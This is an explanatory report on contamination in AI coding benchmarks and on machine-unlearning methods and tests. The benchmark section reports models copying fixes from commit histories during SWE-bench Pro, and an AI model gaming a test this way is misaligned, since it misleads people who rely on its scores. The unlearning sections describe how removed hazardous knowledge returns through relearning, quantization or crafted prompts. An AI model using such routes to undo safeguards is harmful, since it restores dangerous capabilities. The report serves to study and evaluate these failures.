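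OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. The model's reasoning on one of them included the detail that Django, a web framework, had added an "edit_only" parameter around version 4.1. The tests required that parameter, but the task description did not specify it. If all 31 solutions came from memorization, they added 6.2 points to the model's score. The true effect could be smaller, because the model may have inferred some of the hidden requirements from each project's conventions, or larger, because memorization may have helped on other tasks too.

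OpenAI looked for memorization more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It gave GPT-5 each task's reference fix and up to 15 turns to draw out details, and used other models to check that GPT-5 did not reveal too much. All three models recalled specific details of some tasks.

The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest contamination. Gemini received only a task's identification number and reproduced both its description and the fix, which it could hardly have guessed. GPT-5.2 received part of a description that said Django should not query its database when the username is missing. The model produced the correct check for a missing username or password, but a good programmer might have written something similar. Claude recited a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix deleted those lines, so they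 were in the unfixed code that models receive during the test. Reciting them shows that Claude had memorized some of Astropy's code, but not that it knew the fix.

OpenAI could have run the same questioning on fixes that programmers made after the models' training data ended. That would have shown how often 15 turns of hints produce a convincing match without memorization. OpenAI found fewer and weaker matches on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. But the tasks in that benchmark differ in other ways, and some of the fixes may also have been in the training data.

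OpenAI states that models are more likely to succeed on tasks they trained on, but it also did not report how many tasks each model recalled or how much this raised its score. Comparing scores on recalled tasks with scores on the rest would not isolate this effect, because simple fixes may be easier both to remember and to write. The same problem affects a 2024 study of older programming benchmarks, cited in Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). Models did much better on the problems that most resembled their pretraining data, but those may also have been the most routine. New tasks from the same projects, with equally strict tests, would give a more reliable estimate. The audit is a reason to distrust small differences between high scores, but it does not show how many points to subtract from them.

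### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but retracted that advice on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher classed 27.4% as broken, and a separate review by engineers classed 34.1%.

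If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Memorization could explain those passes, but some of the broken tests also accept incomplete fixes. The engineers found such tests in 9.4% of all tasks, which could account for most of the score above 70%.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation because of the broken tasks, but there are also signs of contamination. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it attached a note about "evidence of memorization" to the model's SWE-bench Pro score. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it also said that its memorization checks had flagged some of the problems. Ganhotra criticizes OpenAI for not publishing which tasks it found faulty in either benchmark, so outsiders cannot recalculate the scores without them.

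### Answers found during the test

A model can also find the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of every change to their code. A model with web access could also copy from a published answer key.

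This inflates a score just as memorization does, but a model that had never trained on the benchmark could have copied the same answer, so removing the benchmark from the training data would not help. The testers instead have to remove the later changes from the project's history or block the pages that contain the answers.

The two causes are easier to distinguish than most forms of contamination, because testers can record which files and pages a model opens and can repeat the test without access to the answers. Blocking all web access is a cruder check. It also removes legitimate help such as software manuals, so a lower score would not show that the model had been copying. Questions written after the training data ends protect against memorization, but they protect against search only until their answers appear online.

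## What does unlearning promise, and how is it attempted?

Developers sometimes need to take something out of a model after training. A person may request the deletion of their data, a publisher may object to copied text, or a model may give too much help with dangerous viruses. Retraining a large model without the material can take months. Machine unlearning covers the methods that try to achieve the same thing more cheaply, but people use the word for three different promises:

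- Removal: the model matches one retrained from the start without the data.
- Suppression: the model no longer outputs certain text.
- Loss of knowledge: the model lacks a body of knowledge or a skill, whichever texts it came from.

Suppose a model can recite a lock-picking manual from its training data, and the developer adds a filter that blocks any output sharing 20 consecutive words with the manual. This achieves suppression, because users no longer get the text, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. The model still gives the manual's sentences a much higher probability than a model retrained without the manual would, and it can still explain in other words how to open the lock. Retraining without the manual would achieve removal, but the model might then learn lock-picking from other pages.

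*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that most unlearning methods for generative AI attempt only suppression. Whether that is enough depends on the purpose. In 2019 the European Union's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results about people, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. Lawyers still dispute whether the EU's right to erasure applies to trained models.

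### The retrained model as the standard

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, defined removal formally. Let A be the training algorithm, D a dataset without the example x, and U a procedure that removes x from a trained model. Removal succeeds if, for every set S of possible models,

$$\Pr\big[U(A(D\cup\{x\}),x)\in S\big]=\Pr\big[A(D)\in S\big]$$

The definition compares distributions because training is random, so no single model is the right result. Inspecting one model's parameters therefore can't confirm removal, and the evidence has to come from the procedure that produced them. Removal requires that x have no influence, whereas differential privacy limits that influence in advance but still allows some whenever ε is above zero.

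If the two distributions are identical, so are their average scores on x, and removal therefore leaves no counterfactual memorization of x. In the earlier example, it should lower average accuracy on the heron sentence from 80% to 20%, the average for models that had not trained on it. An average of zero would also be a failure, because a model can guess some of the words without training on the sentence. Unusually bad predictions might even reveal that someone had tried to remove it. Accuracy on the polite closing line should hardly change, falling from 87% to 83%.

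Matching these averages is necessary but not sufficient, because training on x may also have changed the model's predictions for other texts.

### Retraining one shard

Bourtoule and colleagues also proposed a way to achieve removal exactly without retraining on all the data. They called it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. Split the data at random into shards and train a separate model on each.
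2. Add each shard's data in slices, and save the model's parameters before each new slice.
3. Combine the models' predictions, for example by majority vote.
4. To remove an example, return to the parameters saved before its slice and retrain that one model without it.

The other models never trained on the example, so they need no change. With 20 shards and 50 slices, removing one example takes on average about a thirtieth of the computation of full retraining. The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If 39 requests to remove random examples arrive together, they will affect about 17 of the 20 shards.

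With these settings, Bourtoule and colleagues found that SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on a simple dataset of purchases, 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers, and 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests on ImageNet.

The separate models are also less accurate, because each has only a twentieth of the data. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on the two simpler datasets but by 19.45 points on ImageNet, counting a prediction as correct if the right label was among the top five. One possible reason, based on the long-tail theory, is that only one of the 20 models can memorize a given rare example, and the others may outvote it. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop to about 2 points, but the guarantee does not cover that other data.

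According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee also requires deletion requests to be non-adaptive, meaning they do not depend on the models already released. Real requests may break this condition, for example when someone requests deletion because a model leaked their address.

Developers must use SISA from the start of training, so they cannot apply it to an existing language model such as Llama 3 405B. Even if they had used it, copies of one web page could be in many shards, and the model trained on each of those shards would need retraining.

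### Lowering the probability of a text

Approximate methods start from the finished model and train it a little further. The simplest is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set F, the texts that the developer wants to remove. This is the same as minimizing

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\big[\log P_\theta(x)\big]$$

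where θ stands for the parameters and P_θ(x) for the probability that the model gives the text. The hope is to reverse the original training on x. But log P has no lower limit, so the method has no natural stopping point. On the heron sentence, it would pass the correct 20% and continue towards zero. It can also damage everything else that depends on the same parameters.

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this damage "catastrophic collapse". In one of their tests, the model came closest to the retrained model after six updates and then quickly moved away from it. As gradient ascent continued, models eventually produced gibberish.

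Their own method, NPO, slows the process down as a text becomes less probable. They adapted it from a technique that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and kept only the rejected ones. If P₀(x) is the original model's probability for the text and β is a positive setting, NPO minimizes

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{P_\theta(x)}{P_0(x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

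For each text, the gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

$$w(x)=\frac{2\,P_\theta(x)^\beta}{P_\theta(x)^\beta+P_0(x)^\beta}$$

The weight starts at 1. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.02 once the text is a hundredth as probable as it was at the start, so further updates have little effect. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved for a simple classifier that gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

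Both methods can change parameters throughout the network. Developers usually add a retain loss, which is the ordinary training loss on texts the model should still predict well. When Zhang and colleagues removed biographies of invented authors from a model, a moderate retain loss protected its other abilities and brought its answers about those authors closer to a retrained model's. They suspect the retain loss preserves sentence patterns, so the model gives fluent but wrong answers, as a retrained model does.

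NPO still has no access to the retrained model, so its weight depends on how far the probability has fallen from the original, not on how far it should fall. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) adds a stopping point. The method spreads the model's next-token probabilities over more of the vocabulary, and stops training on a token once they are spread widely enough. This prevents runaway forgetting but imitates retraining poorly, because a model that has never trained on a novel still predicts many of the book's common words with confidence.

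BLADE also leaves the original parameters unchanged and puts all its changes into small added matrices, equal in size to about 0.2% of a 7-billion-parameter model. Switching these off restores the original model. A developer can therefore undo a mistake easily, but this also shows that a model's output can change without the underlying information being removed from its parameters.

### Disrupting a whole subject

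A developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of bioweapons cannot list every training text that contributed to that knowledge. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) therefore works from a sample of texts on the subject. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced an early version, called CUT, in *The WMDP Benchmark*.

Each layer of a network turns a text into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Let M_θ(x) be the activations at one chosen layer of the model being changed, and M₀(x) those of the original model. The method minimizes

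$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\big\|M_\theta(x)-(M_0(x)+c\,h)\big\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\big\|M_\theta(x)-M_0(x)\big\|^2$$

The first term pushes the activations for hazardous texts in a direction h, by a distance set by c. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the activations for ordinary texts R, taken from Wikipedia, close to their original values. In the early version, h was the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at [topic]" and "You are an expert at [topic]". Toufikuzzaman and colleagues describe RMU as using random targets instead.

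Only the parameters of the chosen layer and the two before it change. Later layers stay the same but receive altered activations when the text is about the hazardous subject. In one model, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell almost to the level of guessing, while general knowledge scores fell by 1.5 percentage points.

The method did much more damage to subjects close to the target. Scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply, while scores on college biology and computer science held up. Li and colleagues attribute this to their choice of ordinary texts, since general Wikipedia articles do not distinguish harmless virology from hazardous virology. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes it to the method itself, which disturbs activations regardless of the features they encode.

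### Does memorized content have a location?

These side effects would be avoidable if each memorized text had its own place in the network. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) looked for such places in image classifiers. They gave 10% of the training images random wrong labels for the network to memorize. Then, for each image they tested, they switched off the most important neurons until the network's prediction changed. This took about 5 neurons for a mislabelled image and 16 for a correctly labelled one.

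The neurons were scattered over many layers. When the researchers reset a single layer and retrained it only on correctly labelled images, the network usually still gave the memorized wrong labels, so resetting a layer does not reliably remove a memory. The small number of neurons is also weaker evidence of a location than it seems, because a memorized prediction may be easier to disrupt.

Maini and colleagues had more success when they assigned the locations for memorization before training. Some neurons were always active, and each image had a few of its own that were active only when the network trained on it. After training, they switched off all the image-specific neurons. On CIFAR-10, the share of mislabelled images that still got their memorized label fell from 99.3% to 3.1%.

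Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%. The images the network now got wrong were mostly ambiguous or unusual, as the long-tail theory would predict. Accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%, probably because the network had lost so many wrong labels. Applying this to web text would be harder. If a passage had many near-copies, the always-active neurons would train on all of them and could memorize the passage too.

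Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited a trained language model, OLMo-2 7B, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Curvature is how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move in a given direction. A single memorized text has high curvature in a few directions, but these differ from text to text, so they look flat when averaged over many texts. Directions that many texts share stay curved. To target memorization, the researchers therefore deleted the directions that were flat on average.

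To find them, they recorded the activations a entering each weight matrix W and the gradients g at its output, over about 20 million tokens. The main directions of g and a, called u_i and v_j, split the matrix into components:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top},\qquad \text{curvature of component }(i,j)\approx\lambda_i\mu_j$$

Here C_ij is the size of each component, and λ_i and μ_j measure how strongly the gradients and activations vary along the two directions. In three layers, the researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

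The share of memorized training passages that the model recited exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations that had played no part in designing the edit, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method that trained on a list of passages to forget left 60% of the quotations intact. The table shows how much of its original score the edited model kept on different kinds of task:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
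|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for naming companies' chief executives but barely changed for naming countries' largest cities. Ordinary text became about 17% less probable per token.

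The edit clearly suppressed recitation, but the evidence that this depended on curvature is weaker. Deleting the weakest components of the weight matrices, without measuring curvature, worked about as well on this model, though less well on a smaller one. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed the memorized text, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back.

### Recitation relies on general abilities

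Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, give a reason to doubt that anyone could cleanly remove a memorized passage from a model. They continued training Pythia models from the same checkpoint with and without a set of new passages. The model trained without a passage still correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the other model had memorized.

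They then copied internal activations from the first model into the second. This could make the second model produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. At most layers, more than half of the successful transfers also worked when the second model used its own version of the layer, which had never trained on the passage. A few early layers differed more and probably stored some of the passage.

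Some memorized tokens did not depend on the prompt; a closing bracket, for example, depended on the opening one. Huang and colleagues conclude that a model stores information about only some of the tokens and fills in the rest with its general knowledge of language. When they tested existing unlearning methods, slightly altered prompts recovered much of the text, and the one method that resisted these prompts better often made the model repeat itself.

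The results on images and text are compatible. A random label has nothing to do with the rest of the data, so a network can store it separately. Prose has much in common with other text, so deleting everything the model uses to recite a paragraph would damage its ability to write. Unlearning only needs to remove the part that the model could not have predicted without seeing the text in training. That is almost all of a random phone number, so phone numbers may be easier to remove than prose, but none of these experiments tested that.

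### What a model can infer from the remaining data

Even exact removal does not prevent a model from producing the deleted information. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without someone's phone number could still generate it, though this would be very unlikely if the digits are random.

Their example about health is more serious. Suppose a developer removes one person's records and retrains the model, but keeps the records of many similar people. A user who enters the person's address and other public details may still get a correct inference about that person's health. The developer has removed the person's data, since the retrained model never trained on it, but has not protected their privacy.

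The same thing happens with images. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse, because the data includes people's own photographs of him, such as ones taken at Disney World. Anyone trying to prevent this by removing data would have to decide whether to delete those photographs too, and perhaps pictures of other cartoon mice. The retrained model is a clear standard only after that decision is made.

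Suppression doesn't require finding every relevant training example, but it can conflict with deletion. A filter has to recognize what it blocks. Bogen and colleagues note that a company may therefore have to retain a person's information to keep its model from revealing it.

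## How can one test whether unlearned knowledge is gone?

The most direct test is to compare the unlearned model with models retrained without the forget set, but developers who can retrain rarely need unlearning. Researchers therefore either run small experiments, where retraining is practical, or search the unlearned model for signs that the knowledge remains.

### Questions about invented authors

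In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) reduced the compute needed for retraining by using invented knowledge. They had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, then fine-tuned language models on all 4,000 pairs. An unlearning method must then remove what a model learned about 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. Because the pretraining data contained nothing about any of them, a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors can serve as the retrained model.

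For each question q, the researchers compare the probability of five wrong answers with that of a reworded correct answer. They call the result the truth ratio:

$$R=\frac{\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\text{wrong answer}_i\mid q)^{1/n_i}}{P(\text{reworded correct answer}\mid q)^{1/n}}$$

Here n is the number of tokens in an answer, and the root keeps answers from scoring lower just because they are longer. One question is which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. If the correct answer, "historical fiction", gets a value of 0.8 and the wrong answers average 0.2, the ratio is 0.25. A model with no information about her would usually have a higher ratio. The rewording matters because fine-tuning makes the exact training sentence unusually probable.

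A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then checks whether the truth ratios of the unlearned model and the reference model follow the same distribution. Its p-value is the benchmark's measure of "forget quality", and a high value means the test found no clear difference. Maini and colleagues tried four methods, including gradient ascent and training the model to answer "I do not know". None reached a p-value of even 0.05 when the task was to forget two authors. With more authors to forget, some models scored well, but only after becoming unusable.

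A high p-value can also mean that there were too few questions. With two authors, there are only 40 questions, and the two cumulative distributions must differ by about 30 percentage points at some value before the p-value drops below 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 questions, a difference of about 10 points is enough. Forget quality also changes considerably depending on whether the test uses the original answers or the reworded ones, according to *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025).

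### Questions about weapons

WMDP, the benchmark that Li and colleagues introduced with the early version of RMU, tests knowledge that models acquire in pretraining. The version that *TULIP* (2026) describes has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses will score about 25%.

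Li and colleagues aimed for a score near 25%, which is what random guessing would produce. Their method lowered one model's biosecurity score from 65.5% to 29.3%. But a model that had forgotten nothing and always chose answer A would also score about 25%. The goal may also be too low, because a model that had never trained on weapons research could still rule out some wrong answers using ordinary biology.

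They looked for hidden knowledge in two other ways. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the correct answer from the unlearned model's activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. They also searched automatically for prompts that would make the model answer. The search succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps but failed on the unlearned one after 2,500. They concluded that the method had not merely hidden the knowledge.

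Neither result is strong evidence for this. The prompt search covered only one question from each of two subjects. The probe read activations that the method had deliberately disrupted, so it could fail even if the parameters still held the knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that probes also fail on models treated with RMU, even though people have extracted hazardous answers from such models with carefully written prompts.

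### Testing each example separately

Averages can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose models that never trained on two sentences correctly predict 20% of the tokens in each. If an unlearned model correctly predicts 0% of the first and 40% of the second, its average is also 20%, even though unlearning went too far on the first sentence and not far enough on the second.

In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) adapted the likelihood-ratio attack, which judges each example against its own reference models, to test unlearning. The adapted attack tries to distinguish models that trained on an example and then unlearned it from models that never trained on it. If unlearning works, the two groups behave alike, so the attack does no better than chance.

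In one study, researchers trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and had each one unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images. They then compared two attacks that guess whether a model was trained on a given image: a common one that applies a single rule to all images, and one that fits a separate rule to each image. Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After the two most effective unlearning methods, the common attack was right less than 55% of the time, which suggests that unlearning had almost completely succeeded. But the per-image attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. The common attack had overstated the methods' success, although it ranked them in much the same order.

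The difference was greater for a language model. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers and 300 texts that they would later try to remove: random strings, invented private details, and false statements, such as that the moon is partly made of cheddar cheese. When they tried to remove the private details or the false statements by training further on the other data, the per-example attack remained more than 80% accurate throughout.

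It is hard to know when to stop unlearning. Unlearning the random strings worked best after two epochs. By the tenth, the attack was as accurate as before unlearning, because the model's loss on the strings had become abnormally high. The researchers then tried to stop unlearning each string once its probability fell to the average for models never trained on it. Many probabilities kept falling anyway, probably because the model was learning to give every random string a high loss. The attack was still more than 75% accurate.

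An accurate membership inference attack shows that the unlearned model differs from a retrained one, but not that anyone can recover the text. This difference is enough to harm someone if being in the dataset is sensitive, as it is for a clinic's patients. It matters less to a developer who wants to remove knowledge of weapons. As Deeb and Roger note, membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data, and a model can learn the same fact from many other texts.

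Unlearning can also expose the data a model is supposed to keep. With one method, the attack became more accurate on nearly 70% of the retained images. Hayes and colleagues suggest this happens because many methods train further on the retained data, which makes overfitting more likely.

### Relearning and its confound

A relearning test trains the unlearned model a little further and measures how much of the forgotten knowledge returns. If a few examples restore everything, the knowledge was probably still in the model, but the extra training may also have taught it the facts again. A model could learn a person's phone number from a few repetitions even if it had never encountered the number before.

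One control is to apply the same recovery procedure to a model retrained without the forget set. A 2026 survey, *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization*, did this with image classifiers. The researchers removed one class of images from a network trained on CIFAR-10, then tried to recover it with a procedure that could move the parameters only a limited distance. When they had removed the class by gradient ascent, recovery brought accuracy on it almost back to the original level, well above that of the retrained network after the same procedure. When they had removed it by ten epochs of further training on the other images, accuracy stayed close to the retrained network's.

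The result suggests that ordinary forgetting during further training can remove knowledge more thoroughly than gradient ascent, although the further training also used more data and more updates. It may not apply to individual facts in a language model, because the networks were small and each had forgotten an entire class. The survey includes one experiment on a language model, Mistral 7B, in which small parameter changes could restore performance on a task that the model had seemed to forget.

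### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger found a way to avoid teaching the answers again without having to retrain a large model. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has completely lost this information, its parameters would be no different had the correct year been 1949, apart from the randomness of training. In terms of mutual information, the condition for unlearned parameters U(θ) and a correct answer Y is

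$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large network, so they test whether an attacker can recover the answer:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Divide the facts at random into a large group T and a small group V.
4. Train the unlearned model on the facts in T.
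5. Test it on the facts in V.

The extra training contains no answers to the questions in V, but it can undo a general tendency to hide answers, such as by giving wrong dates. If accuracy on V recovers, the facts must have remained in the parameters.

Deeb and Roger tested Llama 3 8B with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. They used the years of twentieth-century events, questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU, and WMDP questions after removing those that overlapped. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on random wrong answers. They defined the recovery rate as

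$$\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

Both models get the same practice with the question format, so practice alone cannot produce a high recovery rate. For all three methods, the recovery rate exceeded 88% when unlearning had reduced accuracy on other questions by no more than 5%. Even when stronger unlearning with RMU damaged the model enough to cut its accuracy on retained questions to 25%, its accuracy on the historical dates was still high after training on T.

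The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scores 80%, a model that knows nothing and scores 25% by guessing would have a recovery rate of 31%. A rate of 88% would correspond to a score of about 70%, so the unlearned model would have regained a little over four fifths of the original's advantage over guessing.

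A test like this must detect hidden facts without falsely detecting absent ones. Deeb and Roger checked both requirements with randomly generated names and birth years. A model that had not trained on any of them scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, so the birth years in T revealed little about the others. To create a model with hidden facts, they trained only the first half of its layers on the birth years, then unlearned some of the birth years by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell to 35%, and training on T quickly brought it back to 83%.

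In the main experiment with birthdays, gradient ascent and training on wrong answers did much better than they had on facts from pretraining, with recovery rates below 35%. The original model cannot score more than 100%, so the unlearned models must have scored below 35%, close to the 31.2% of a model that had never learned the birthdays. RMU still had a high recovery rate.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse. They tried only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, but the result is a reason to be cautious about TOFU, which also uses fine-tuning to teach its facts. A method could remove the facts about TOFU's invented authors and still fail to remove knowledge from pretraining.

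Failure to recover the facts would not prove that they are gone. If a model stored each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might reveal nothing about V. The test also requires facts that are independent of one another, so it cannot be used for a skill such as programming, where training on some tasks improves performance on the rest.

### Rounding the parameters

Sometimes unlearned knowledge returns without further training. People often quantize a model, which means reducing the precision of its parameters so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested the effect of this on models that had unlearned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. When the unlearning method also protected the models' other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge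 at full precision and 83% after quantization to 4 bits per parameter.

With N bits, simple quantization rounds each parameter w to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Suppose the largest parameter in a group is 0.8, and unlearning changes another from 0.236 to 0.229. With 4 bits, the step size is 0.1, so both values round to 0.2 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the step size is 0.00625, so the two values remain different. In the experiments, models reduced to 8 bits behaved much like those at full precision.

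Unlearning methods keep their changes this small to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues note that three common benchmarks use learning rates of at most 0.00001, a thirtieth of the peak rate in Llama 3 8B's original training. A higher rate makes the changes more likely to survive rounding but does more damage. The researchers reduced the damage by updating only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set, but the results depended heavily on the settings.

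If unlearned knowledge returns when the model's parameters are rounded, that is especially clear evidence that it was still in the model, because simple rounding uses no training data and cannot teach the model anything. Passing this test is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, since a method that changes the parameters more would pass even if it only hid the knowledge. Researchers have also recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge in several other ways.

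### When a damaged model looks secure

A relearning test can also give a misleadingly good result. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, September 2026) compared unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B and WMDP. The table groups the eleven methods it tested with a relearning attack. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a ratio of 1 means that unlearning did not change perplexity.

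| Methods | Relative fall in accuracy on hazardous questions | Perplexity ratio on general text | Accuracy regained by relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that barely changed the model | about 0% | 1.0–1.7 | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Five, including RMU and NPO | 9–54% | 1.0–1.1 | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Three, including gradient ascent | 55–59% | roughly 100–1,000 | 0 to 1.2 points |

A relearning result needs to be read together with the model's scores before the attack, on both the forgotten material and general tasks. In the last column, the methods in the top and bottom rows look the most resistant to relearning, but those in the top row had removed nothing that could be regained, and those in the bottom row had damaged the models so badly that they could no longer handle ordinary text.

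RMU regained 27 percentage points and a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained 30. Some of this gain could be new learning, because the figures compare each model with itself before the attack, not with a model never trained on the material. The top row suggests that this share is small, since those models still had many wrong answers to correct and the same extra training improved them by at most 0.6 points. However, the questions they got wrong may also have been harder to learn.

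Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of the model's loss to its parameters. Among the eleven models, those whose sensitivity changed most on hazardous text tended to regain the most accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.65). A large change in sensitivity therefore does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone. The effect of a method also varied between models, with RMU causing almost no such change in the larger Qwen3 32B.

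### Making relearning harder

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why unlearning is so easy to reverse. A model's activations vary mostly along a few directions, which many texts share. The researchers found that unlearning mainly changes the activations along these dominant directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of the change. Under simplifying assumptions, they derived the share that T steps of relearning will reverse along a direction with variance σ²:

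$$\text{share reversed}\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma^2T}$$

where c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance would need a hundred times as many steps. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that most of the change occurs in the minor ones.

They used Deeb and Roger's test to evaluate it, alone and with an earlier technique, CIR, which removes dominant directions from the parameter updates. MLP Breaking is another existing unlearning method, which makes the outputs of the feed-forward layers unlike the original ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

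| Method | Cybersecurity questions, after unlearning | Cybersecurity questions, after relearning | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

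Adding MCU to RMU alone made almost no difference, so the dominant directions are at best part of the explanation. Combining MCU with CIR helped considerably. After the attack, the model with the best combination scored only a few points above guessing, and its general knowledge was nearly intact.

This is progress against the attack Xiao and colleagues tested, but it does not prove that the knowledge was removed. By their formula, longer relearning would reverse more of the change, although they also argue that an attacker could never reliably reconstruct the minor directions. They had no comparison model that had never been trained on the material. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, reviewed the three main families of gradient-based methods up to mid-2026 and found that none produced a model equivalent to one retrained without the unlearned data.

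### Models that never trained on the material

Developers can also filter out unwanted material before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes this as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. A filtered model is a useful control for unlearning. A developer can train two otherwise identical models, one with the material and one without, apply unlearning to the first, and then give both the same relearning test. If the unlearned model regains some knowledge faster than the filtered model learns it, that knowledge was probably still there.

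A filtered model may still be good at the task the developer was worried about. Suppose a developer removes cyberattack material from a model's training data, and the model scores 80% on a hacking test, compared with 90% for an otherwise identical model trained on everything. The filter may have missed some material, but a capable model can also work out many attacks from general programming knowledge.

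A score of 80% could therefore be the correct result of unlearning if the developer promised only to remove the data, but it would be a failure if the developer promised that the model can no longer help hackers. A test's designers have to specify which promise they are checking before anyone can say what score would count as success.

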